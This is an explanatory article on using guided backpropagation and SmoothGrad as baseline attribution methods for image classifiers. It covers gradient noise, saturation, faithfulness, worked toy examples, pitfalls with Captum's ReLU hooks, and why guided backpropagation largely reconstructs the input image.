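# Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad as baselines for explaining image classifiers

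## What an attribution map shows and why it needs a baseline

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel or small patch of the picture a number for its importance to the classifier's output. People usually view the array as a heatmap, and many papers call it a saliency map. Guided backpropagation (2014) and SmoothGrad (2017) both make such maps from the gradient of the classifier's score. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture. Neither needs training of its own, so both are convenient to run alongside newer methods.

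### The classifier and its gradient

The classifiers are neural networks. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers (one each for red, green and blue at every pixel) and passes through a series of layers. A layer typically computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. In many networks this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, a layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position. Its output is a stack of grids, called feature maps, each showing where in the picture some pattern occurs. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed.

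The final layer produces one number per class, called the logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. A network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, commonly has 1,000 classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but attribution methods mostly work from the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they used gradients to generate pictures typical of a class. The probability of a class can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall, so it mixes evidence for that class with evidence against the others.

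Their paper also turned the plain gradient into a map for these networks. The plain gradient is the unmodified derivative of one class's logit with respect to each input pixel. Computing it takes one forward pass through the network, then a backward pass that applies the chain rule layer by layer from the logit to the pixels. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the unit's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are computed all the way back to the pixels. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. The whole map takes one backward pass and requires no hand-drawn boxes or outlines around objects.

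A picture of two pixels shows what these numbers mean. Suppose the logit is linear:

S(x) = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂

The gradient is (3, −0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.005. The map therefore scores the first pixel as six times as important as the second. The map is the same for every picture because a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

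Sensitivity of this kind differs from contribution. If the pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.9, the logit is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. The two pixels contribute amounts of similar size, although their gradients differ in size by a factor of six. For this reason, some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value zero, a black ball on a white background can then never show up in the map, however much the classifier depends on it.

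Subtracting a threshold from the sum and applying a ReLU gives S(x) = ReLU(3x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1). For the picture (0.6, 0.4), the inner sum is 0.6, so the ReLU is on and the gradient is (3, −0.5) as before. For (0.2, 0.9), the inner sum is −0.85, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero for both pixels. The map now depends on the picture. A deep network contains a very large number of ReLUs, and its plain gradient describes only a linear approximation that holds very close to one image. The gradient measures how the logit would respond to tiny changes in the pixels, which is narrower than explaining why the classifier gave its answer.

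### Noise and saturation

On a real photograph, the plain gradient tends to look like specks clustered only roughly around the object. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three proposed explanations. The network may really depend on scattered pixels. The gradient may change sharply with tiny changes to the image. Or important features may have small gradients because the score has levelled off, which would make them faint in the map.

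Smilkov and colleagues observed these jumps directly. They moved an image along a line in image space so short that both ends looked identical to a person, and the network classified every step correctly. The derivatives at a single pixel still changed a great deal along the way. This is expected of a function built from ReLUs, since its slope can change abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off. Depth seems to worsen the problem. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that gradients in plain deep networks increasingly resemble white noise as layers are added, and that the effect is much weaker in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. However, that analysis applies to networks at initialisation, before any training.

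In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced part of the noise to max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. They measured how much fine-grained variation the gradient carries at each layer of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and found a jump at each max-pooling step. On the way back through the network, the gradient passes only to the position that held the largest value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling weakened it. They also filtered the fine variation out of the gradient, and the result predicted small changes in the network's output almost as well as the full gradient did.

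The untrained network is the most informative case, because noise that is present before training cannot reflect anything the network has learned about gazelles. This does not show that all of the noise is meaningless. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that networks trained to resist small hostile changes to their inputs often have sharper and sparser gradients, so both training and architecture matter. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the origin of the noise as uncertain. The derivative is correct despite the noise, but a derivative at one exact point may not be a good measure of importance.

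Saturation is a separate defect that would remain even if the gradient were perfectly smooth. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives the input no importance, even though only the input could have moved the output from 0 to 1. In a photograph, an animal's most obvious feature might similarly be missing from the map because slightly strengthening that feature no longer changes the logit.

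Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a blank reference image x′, usually black, to the actual picture x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and for the reference image, a property called completeness. However, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the averaging along the path as incomplete and the resulting maps as still substantially noisy.

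### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A cleaner map is easier to read, but it may be no more accurate about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They were writing about language models, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers.

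*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares attribution maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in an image. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An edge detector uses neither a classifier nor training data, so its output cannot faithfully explain anything about Inception v3. It is still plausible, because it outlines the object that a person would name, and a viewer who did not know where the picture came from could easily accept it as an explanation.

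An accurate map can also score badly. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients marked pixels on both the leaf and the insect. If the network does use the leaf as evidence, the map should include it, but those pixels would lower a score based on how much of the map falls inside a box around the butterfly.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, since a person who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems slightly too strong, because an experimenter can sometimes build a model or a dataset in which the right answer is known beforehand, but it holds for an ordinary network and an ordinary photograph. It applies to SmoothGrad in particular, because Smilkov and colleagues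 acknowledged that they had no ground truth and judged their maps by eye, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so a search for a case where it is unfaithful will nearly always succeed.

### Other maps and other networks

Some explanations work at a coarser level than single pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each by the gradient of the class's logit averaged over that map, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The result has only 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used, and software enlarges it to the size of the image.

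*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the second main design of classifier. It cuts the picture into square patches (196 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and patches 16 pixels wide) and passes them through layers of self-attention, which mix information between patches in proportions that depend on their content. Its non-linear function is the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Guided backpropagation has a special rule that applies at ReLUs, so it cannot be applied to a vision transformer unchanged.

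A learned attention explanation comes from an extra module trained to explain a classifier by weighting regions or features. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) attaches such a module to feature maps from several layers of a classifier whose weights stay frozen. After training, the module produces maps for all classes in a single forward pass. "Attention" here refers to the added module, which does not depend on the attention layers inside a vision transformer, so T-TAME also works on convolutional networks.

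### Two meanings of "baseline"

"Baseline" has two unrelated meanings, and a single paper can use both. In integrated gradients, it is the blank reference image from which the path starts. In experiments, it is an established method against which researchers compare a new one. From here on, "baseline" means the established method, and "reference image" means the blank image.

Such a comparison is needed partly because attribution methods disagree so much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Rank correlation is 1 when two maps order the pixels identically and 0 when their orderings are unrelated.) A new method's maps will therefore almost certainly look different from those of older methods, and this difference alone does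 not show that the new method is better.

A score is also hard to interpret on its own. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, which record how the class score changes when a patch of the image is covered. The average rank correlation over 2,510 images was 0.254, which looks low in isolation but is higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation on the same test. The difference supports their claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful, but only to the extent that occlusion is itself a good measure of faithfulness.

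Attribution methods also differ in how much computation they need. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each take one backward pass per map, according to Sarpong and Commey, and SmoothGrad takes one for each noisy copy. Methods that repeatedly cover parts of the picture and record the effect usually need hundreds or thousands of forward passes, according to Ntrougkas and colleagues. Their own module runs quickly but must be trained for each new classifier. Comparing these methods with a baseline that needs little computation and no training shows whether the extra effort improves the maps. If a trained module does no better on a faithfulness test than a method that takes a few dozen backward passes, there is little reason to train it for faithfulness.

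Beating a weak baseline may mean little. A baseline is weak if its maps hardly depend on the classifier, or if it is a good method with badly chosen settings. It would make sense to include an edge detector as well, because it uses nothing from the classifier and any useful explanation ought to beat it.

To use guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad as baselines, one must first compute the guided backpropagation map and understand why it so often resembles the input image. The next step is SmoothGrad, which requires choosing a noise level and a number of copies, followed by the variants that summarise the noisy maps in other ways. One can then test whether the maps change with the model and the class, and measure their faithfulness by removing pixels or by using cases with known answers. After that, the maps can be used to search for a flaw in a classifier and to compare with learned attention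 explanations, where making the set-up fair needs as much care as the maps. The last step is to decide how much the result can establish.

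## Computing a guided backpropagation map

Guided backpropagation began as a way to examine single units inside a network. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) tested whether convolutional networks need max-pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution that moves two positions at a time, which shrinks the feature maps just as much. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs, one such network had an error rate of 9.08%, compared with 9.31% for a network of the same size with max-pooling. They trained a larger version on ImageNet, then tried to see what its units had learned, but the existing method failed on the higher layers.

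The deconvolution approach of Zeiler and Fergus sets every unit in a layer to zero except one and sends that unit's activation backward to the pixels. The resulting picture shows what activated the unit. Max-pooling discards the position of the value it keeps, so the method records these positions, called switches, during the forward pass and uses them on the way back. Because the switches depend on the input image, the picture is specific to that image.

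A network without max-pooling has no switches for the deconvnet to use. The deconvnet still worked in the first three layers, where each unit responds to a fairly fixed pattern that can be drawn without information about the image. In higher layers, it produced no sharp or recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explain that a higher unit responds to many different-looking inputs, so there is no single pattern to draw and the method needs information about the image it is explaining. The plain gradient contains this information because it depends on which ReLUs the image switched on, so they combined it with the deconvnet to create guided backpropagation.

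### Three rules at a ReLU

The plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ only in what happens at a ReLU on the way back. Let a be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and g the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass. The ReLU then passes down:

- Plain gradient: g if a > 0, otherwise 0
- Deconvolution: g if g > 0, otherwise 0
- Guided backpropagation: g if a > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

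At the last ReLU layer before the logit, a negative g means that increasing the unit's output would lower the class's logit. In earlier layers, g is no longer a true derivative under the second and third rules, because those rules have already altered it in later layers. The documentation of TorchRay, Facebook's library of attribution methods, calls such values pseudo-gradients.

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one logit is small enough to work through by hand:

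h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

S = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃

For the input (2, 1), the three sums are 3, 1 and −1, so the first two units are on and the third is off. The logit is 6 − 3 = 3. On the backward pass, the units receive the output weights 2, −3 and 1 as signals.

| Hidden unit | a | g | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
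| h₂ | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each value that survives is multiplied by the unit's input weights, which are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the results add up to the map:

- Plain gradient: 2(1, 1) − 3(1, −1) = (−1, 5)
- Deconvolution: 2(1, 1) + 1(−1, 1) = (1, 3)
- Guided backpropagation: 2(1, 1) = (2, 2)

Only the plain gradient correctly predicts how the logit changes with the inputs. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the logit from 3 to 2.9, whereas the guided value of 2 would predict a rise of 0.2. The guided map also gives both inputs the same importance, although the logit is five times as sensitive to the second. The difference arises because guided backpropagation drops the signal through h₂, which is active and lowers the logit. Deconvolution drops this signal too, and adds one through h₃, which was off and contributed nothing to the logit.

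Suppose a second class has output weights 4, −1 and 1. Its plain gradient is 4(1, 1) − 1(1, −1) = (3, 5), and its guided map is 4(1, 1) = (4, 4). Software usually scales each map to its own maximum before displaying it, so the guided maps for the two classes, (2, 2) and (4, 4), would look identical. The plain gradients, (−1, 5) and (3, 5), differ in the sign of their first entry, so a small increase in the first input lowers the first class's score but raises the second's.

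The class can still affect a guided map, but at the last ReLU layer only through active units with positive weights. If a third class had the weights 2, 3 and 1, its guided map would be 2(1, 1) + 3(1, −1) = (5, −1). The map can contain a negative value because the rule removes negative signals only at the ReLUs, and the weights between the first ReLU layer and the pixels can make the signal negative again. The example shows only that two classes can share a map. In real networks, maps for different classes often look alike, and later theoretical work traced this to the method's tendency to recover the input image.

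### The original evidence

To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added 2 by 2 max-pooling to their trained ImageNet network, which gave deconvolution the switches it needs. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Because adding the pooling after training might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, they also tried a network trained with max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner images.

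These were comparisons by eye, on a handful of images for the highest layers. They are good evidence that the pattern of active ReLUs can replace the switches, which was the method's purpose, but they did not test faithfulness.

### From the rule to a map

To explain a classification, one treats the class's logit as the unit of interest. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, has a ready-made version of the method. For a single image, a whole map takes a few lines:

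```
from captum.attr import GuidedBackprop

model.eval()
g = GuidedBackprop(model).attribute(image, target=c)
s = g.abs().amax(dim=1)
s = s.clamp(max=s.quantile(0.99))
```

The call to `eval` turns off dropout, which would otherwise disable units at random and change the map from run to run. TorchRay does this automatically.

The number `c` selects the class. In effect, the backward pass starts with a 1 at that class's output and a 0 at all the others. The output should be a logit, but some models end with a softmax and return probabilities, as the network in Captum's own usage example does. This matters more for guided backpropagation than one might expect. Suppose the small network above ended with a softmax over its first two classes. The gradient of the first class's probability would reach the hidden units as a positive multiple of the difference between the two sets of output weights:

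(2, −3, 1) − (4, −1, 1) = (−2, −2, 0)

None of these is positive, so the guided map would be entirely blank. Removing the softmax before computing the map avoids this.

Captum overrides the ReLUs by attaching a hook, a function that PyTorch runs during the backward pass, to every ReLU module. By the time the hook runs, PyTorch's ordinary rule has already removed the signal wherever a was negative, so the hook only has to set the remaining negative values to zero. For deconvolution, the hook instead takes the signal as it arrived from the layer above and sets its negative values to zero. TorchRay replaces the ReLU function with one that has the same forward pass and a guided backward pass. The documented condition is a > 0, while the code also lets the signal through at a = 0, but a is a sum and is rarely exactly zero.

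The third line after the import takes the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel, as TorchRay does by default. This discards the sign, so a bright pixel in the map may come from a positive or a negative value.

The last line clips outliers, because a few extreme pixels can make the rest of the map look black. Clipping at the 99th percentile is common, though TorchRay does not clip. In a 224 by 224 map, clipping at that percentile ties about 500 of the highest of the 50,176 values. This is fine for display, but a test that ranks the pixels should use the unclipped map.

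### Errors that go unnoticed

The most common mistake is to use a network whose ReLUs Captum cannot find. PyTorch offers the ReLU both as a module, which is an object stored in the network, and as a function called during the forward pass. Captum attaches hooks only to modules. If a network uses only the function, Captum returns the plain gradient instead of a guided backpropagation map. If it uses both, the map is a mixture of the two methods. Neither case raises an error. Captum prints a warning that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations, but it does so on every run, before looking for any.

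According to Captum's *FAQ*, users should therefore create each ReLU as a module in the network's constructor, and they cannot use networks compiled with PyTorch's JIT, which do not support hooks. TorchRay avoids the first restriction in most cases by replacing the underlying ReLU function. This covers both direct calls and ReLU modules, because the module itself calls the function, as an error trace in the forum thread *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch* shows. It would still miss a ReLU written another way, such as a clamp at zero.

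Some networks use one ReLU module at several points, which can cause errors in hand-written versions of guided backpropagation. If the code stores each module's activations on the forward pass and looks them up on the backward pass, it will find only those from the module's last use and apply the wrong mask at the earlier ones. Captum's version should be less vulnerable, because its hook needs only the signal passing through at that moment. Captum's warnings about reuse concern another method, DeepLift, and attributions for inner layers or units.

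In-place modules, which save memory by overwriting their input, can also interfere with hooks. In the thread *Getting this warning; Output 0 of BackwardHookFunctionBackward is a view*, someone using Captum with a standard 34-layer ResNet solved the problem by switching off the in-place option in every ReLU. Recent versions of PyTorch often stop with a visible error. The thread *Register_full_backward_hook returns None* describes a worse case, in which PyTorch 1.8.1 never called the hook, although a newer build ran the same code correctly. In *Recent autograd hooks improvements*, PyTorch's developers report fixing a bug that silently gave incorrect results when hooks were combined with in-place changes.

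The three-unit network is a convenient test for an implementation. For the input (2, 1) and the first class, a correct implementation returns (2, 2). A result of (−1, 5) means that the override never took effect, and (1, 3) means that the code computes deconvolution. The ReLUs in the network under study may be written differently, so one can also compare that network's guided map with its plain gradient on a few images. If the two are identical, the override has almost certainly failed. To catch a partial failure, one can check that the signal has no negative values just after it passes back through each ReLU.

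### Networks without ReLUs

On a vision transformer with GELUs, Captum finds no ReLU modules to override and returns the plain gradient. TorchRay would do the same, since it replaces only the ReLU function. According to its documentation, layers without a rule keep their ordinary backward pass, which may be unsuitable for them. A comparison that lists "guided backpropagation" as a baseline for a standard vision transformer may therefore contain the plain gradient twice.

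A guided rule for the GELU can be written in more than one way. The derivative of a ReLU is always 0 or 1, so removing negative signals before or after multiplying by it gives the same result. The GELU's derivative ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13 and is negative for inputs below about −0.75. For such inputs, the multiplication makes a negative signal from the layer above positive, so removing negative values beforehand would block the signal, while removing them afterward would let it through. Attention layers are a further difficulty because they mix patches with no ReLU or GELU at the point of mixing, so a rule for activation functions would not remove their negative signals. Any such adaptation is a new method, and results for guided backpropagation on convolutional networks may not carry over to it.

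### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on a photograph containing both animals. Their own Grad-CAM separated the two but was too coarse to show details such as the cat's stripes. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map of the chosen layer, Z its number of cells and yᶜ the logit of class c, the weights αₖ and the Grad-CAM map L are:

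αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map L to the size of the image and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map for the same class, so the product is zero wherever L is zero. Guided backpropagation supplies the fine detail, and Grad-CAM supplies most of the information about the class.

A study with 43 online workers supports this division of labour. Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs containing objects of exactly two categories and asked which category a map depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing would give about 50%, so guided backpropagation alone does not seem to have helped them identify the class. Deconvolution did somewhat better at 53.33%, although its pictures were less attractive. The small network behaves the same way,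 since its deconvolution maps for the first two classes, (1, 3) and (3, 5), differ even after scaling.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Guided Grad-CAM with occlusion maps. Its rank correlation was 0.261, barely above Grad-CAM's 0.254, so the fine detail from guided backpropagation added very little. This makes Guided Grad-CAM a poor substitute for guided backpropagation as a baseline, because a good score may be almost entirely due to Grad-CAM. A comparison that includes Guided Grad-CAM should also include Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation separately.

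Captum includes an implementation of Guided Grad-CAM, and its documentation recommends using the last convolutional layer. By default, the implementation enlarges the Grad-CAM map by copying the nearest cell, whereas the original method interpolates smoothly between cells. With a 14 by 14 map and a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell becomes a 16 by 16 pixel block, and the block edges can be visible in the final product. Setting the interpolation mode to "bilinear" restores the original behaviour. Captum's implementation also depends on the same ReLU hooks as guided backpropagation. If the hooks fail, it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the plain gradient, and the error is harder to spot because the result still highlights the right region.

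## Why guided backpropagation largely redraws the image

The guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look alike because the method largely redraws the photograph. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a simple network with random weights and argues less formally that something similar happens in trained networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing about cats or dogs, so any recognisable cat in its map must come from the input image.

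### A network with random weights

The network in the proof has an input layer, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and an output layer that produces the logits. The convolutional layer has N small sets of weights, called filters. Let yⱼ be the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter, and vᵢⱼ the weight that connects filter i at patch j to the logit of the class to be explained. The logit is then:

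S = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

All the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

A filter is active on a patch if wᵢ · yⱼ is positive, which means that the filter and patch vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. Guided backpropagation keeps a filter only if it is active and its output weight is positive. For each patch, it adds up the kept filters, each multiplied by its output weight, and then adds together the results for overlapping patches.

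An example with eight filters in two dimensions shows the effect. Each filter has length 1, neighbouring filters point 45 degrees apart, and the patch points along the first axis, midway between two filters. Four filters are active, at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees on either side of the patch. Their sideways components cancel, so their average is (0.65, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch.

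Now suppose the active filters at +22.5 and −67.5 degrees have an output weight of 1, and those at −22.5 and +67.5 degrees have an output weight of −1. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive weights, which add up to (1.31, −0.54), an arrow 22.5 degrees away from the patch. The plain gradient also subtracts the other two filters, whose sum is (1.31, 0.54). The result is (0, −1.08), at right angles to the patch.

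For another class, with the signs of these weights reversed, the guided result is (1.31, 0.54), again 22.5 degrees from the patch. The plain gradient becomes (0, 1.08), the negative of its value for the original class.

With many filters, guided backpropagation keeps a large random sample of the active ones, and their average points in almost exactly the same direction as the image patch. A different class gives a different sample with nearly the same average. The plain gradient subtracts one such sample from another, so the direction they share cancels.

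The general proof multiplies two means. The mean of a Gaussian weight after its negative values have become zero is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. The mean of a filter, counting inactive filters as zero, is c/√(2π) times yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖, the patch scaled to length 1. Because the output weights and the filters are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means:

| Method | Mean output weight | Mean filter | Mean product |
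|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | (c/√(2π)) yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ | 0 |
| Deconvolution | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| Guided | c/√(2π) | (c/√(2π)) yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ | (c²/2π) yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ |

Deconvolution has a mean of zero because it includes the inactive filters, which cancel the active ones. Both factors are nonzero only in guided backpropagation. In a sum of N such products, the mean part grows in proportion to N and the random part only in proportion to √N, so the guided result approaches the direction of the patch as N increases. The other two methods have only the random part, which Nie and colleagues show is approximately Gaussian noise. Noise is the correct result for the plain gradient, because the pixels that affect a random network's logit are random.

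The last step sums the patches to form an image. Every patch in the result has length 1, so the sum is proportional to the original image only if the original patches also had roughly equal lengths. The proof assumes this and ignores pixels near the border. Real photographs have bright and dark patches, so the map should show dark regions more strongly than the photograph does, but the image should still be recognisable. The final expression does not include the class.

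### How many filters it takes

The result holds when the number of filters is "sufficiently large". Nie and colleagues estimate that an error of ε requires on the order of p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in each filter. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so for an error of 0.1 the formula gives 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters. Because the formula leaves out constants and other factors, they describe the requirement as at most on the order of a thousand filters.

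In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the whole image, so p is the number of values in the image. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the same formula gives about 15 million units. The proof therefore predicts that a convolutional layer of ordinary size can redraw the image but a fully connected one cannot.

Nie and colleagues tested this with an ImageNet photograph of a tabby cat and two random networks, one with 256 convolutional filters of 7 by 7 pixels and the other with 4,096 fully connected units. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat with the convolutional network and noise with the fully connected one. The plain gradient and deconvolution produced noise with both.

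They then varied the size of the layers, shrinking the picture to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network to save computation. Even 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. The estimate does not fully explain this, because it requires far more than 64 filters of this size. Overlap between patches probably helps. The 7 by 7 filters move two pixels at a time, so about a dozen patches cover each pixel, and some of their errors should cancel when the method adds the patches up.

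The analysis also helps explain why deconvolution needed max-pooling in the experiments by Springenberg and colleagues. The value that max-pooling keeps usually comes from an active filter, so the switches exclude most inactive filters and deconvolution behaves much like guided backpropagation. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random convolutional network, the deconvolution map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. Some inactive filters still get through, which may account for the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps.

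### Deeper networks

A deep network passes the signal back through many layers before it reaches the first set of filters. Nie and colleagues argue that, with random weights, the signal arriving there still behaves approximately like independent Gaussian values with mean zero. If so, the first layer redraws the image just as in the simple network. They confirmed the effect on a randomly initialised VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, where guided backpropagation reproduced even the fine details of the input.

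Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out a gap in extending the proof. The proof can multiply the two means only if the signal is independent of the layer's activations. After guided backpropagation passes through one layer, the signal tends to resemble that layer's activations, so it is no longer independent of them.

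They show that this dependence should help rather than hurt. Suppose a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in length. Passing back a signal that matches the layer's activations then gives a result at least as close to the layer's input as passing back independent random values would. A good match in one layer thus improves the match in the layer below. Random weight vectors in high dimensions nearly meet these conditions, but trained ones meet them less closely. The theorem also covers only one layer at a time.

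Zheng and colleagues tested the effect on VGG-16 by applying the guided rule to more and more layers, starting from the top, and using the plain gradient in the rest. They measured the cosine between the map and the image, which is 1 when the two are proportional. The cosine rose steadily as more layers used the guided rule, and it was considerably higher with random weights than with trained ones.

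They also found that the weights need not be Gaussian. Random weights from a ring-shaped distribution, which favours no direction, redrew the image about as well, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse. They present this as evidence against the earlier theory, but Nie and colleagues proved only that Gaussian weights are sufficient. The result suggests that redrawing the image depends on whether the filters point evenly in all directions.

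### What training changes

Trained filters are unevenly spread across directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and disappear from the map. Later layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map of a trained network as a partial recovery of the image, containing the patches that still have an active path to the logit.

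This filtering would make the map depend on the class only if different classes used different paths. They argue that classes do not, claiming that every unit in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, which comes after all the convolutional layers, has nearly the same guided map, F(x). The guided map for a class is a weighted sum of these unit maps, and the weights are never negative because the rule has removed the negative signals. Such a sum is again F(x), apart from its overall brightness, so the class makes no visible difference.

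The evidence for this claim is weak. Nie and colleagues show that the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units have very similar histograms, but two units can have the same distribution of weights and still apply them to entirely different inputs. The argument also relies on VGG-16's fully connected layers. They found similar maps for ResNet-50, which has a different structure, but these maps had extra grid-like textures that they tentatively attributed to skip connections and did not analyse. The case for trained networks is therefore mainly experimental.

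### Experiments on trained networks

Nie and colleagues measured how much the choice of class changes the map. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they chose two classes at random and computed the distance between the maps for those classes, using both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution.

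The small distances are more informative than the large ones. Two noisy maps can be far apart even if neither locates anything relevant to its class, and the plain gradient's distance was large even in the random network, which had learned no classes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that guided maps barely depend on the class, but it is poor evidence that plain gradients identify the pixels important to each class.

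Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, also used VGG-16 and compared the maps for the classes with the highest and lowest scores. They computed the rank correlation between descriptions of the edges in the two maps. Averaged over the images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of photographs that often contain several objects, the correlation was 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.44 for the plain gradient.

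These two methods differ only in whether negative signals pass through the ReLUs, so comparing them directly tests the proposed cause. Khakzar and colleagues made the same change to RectGrad, a related method that keeps a signal only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. When they let large negative products through as well, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.72. They caution that even the plain gradient's maps looked insensitive to the class on many images.

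Nie and colleagues also added an imperceptible perturbation, designed to cause an error, to a photograph that the trained VGG-16 classified as a panda. The network classified the result as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The plain gradient changed considerably, but the guided and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same. A method that redraws the image should behave this way, since the image had hardly changed, but Nie and colleagues illustrate this with a single photograph.

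Their experiments with partly trained networks show that the remaining information comes mostly from the earlier convolutional layers. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded weights for more convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Once all but the last few convolutional layers had trained weights, loading the rest, including those of the fully connected layers that turn features into a decision, made almost no difference.

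They then did the reverse and randomised a single layer of the trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the map. Randomising a layer in the third of the five convolutional blocks left a clean picture that still showed much of the background, and randomising one in the fifth block left a clean picture without the background. The early layers therefore affect the map more than the later ones.

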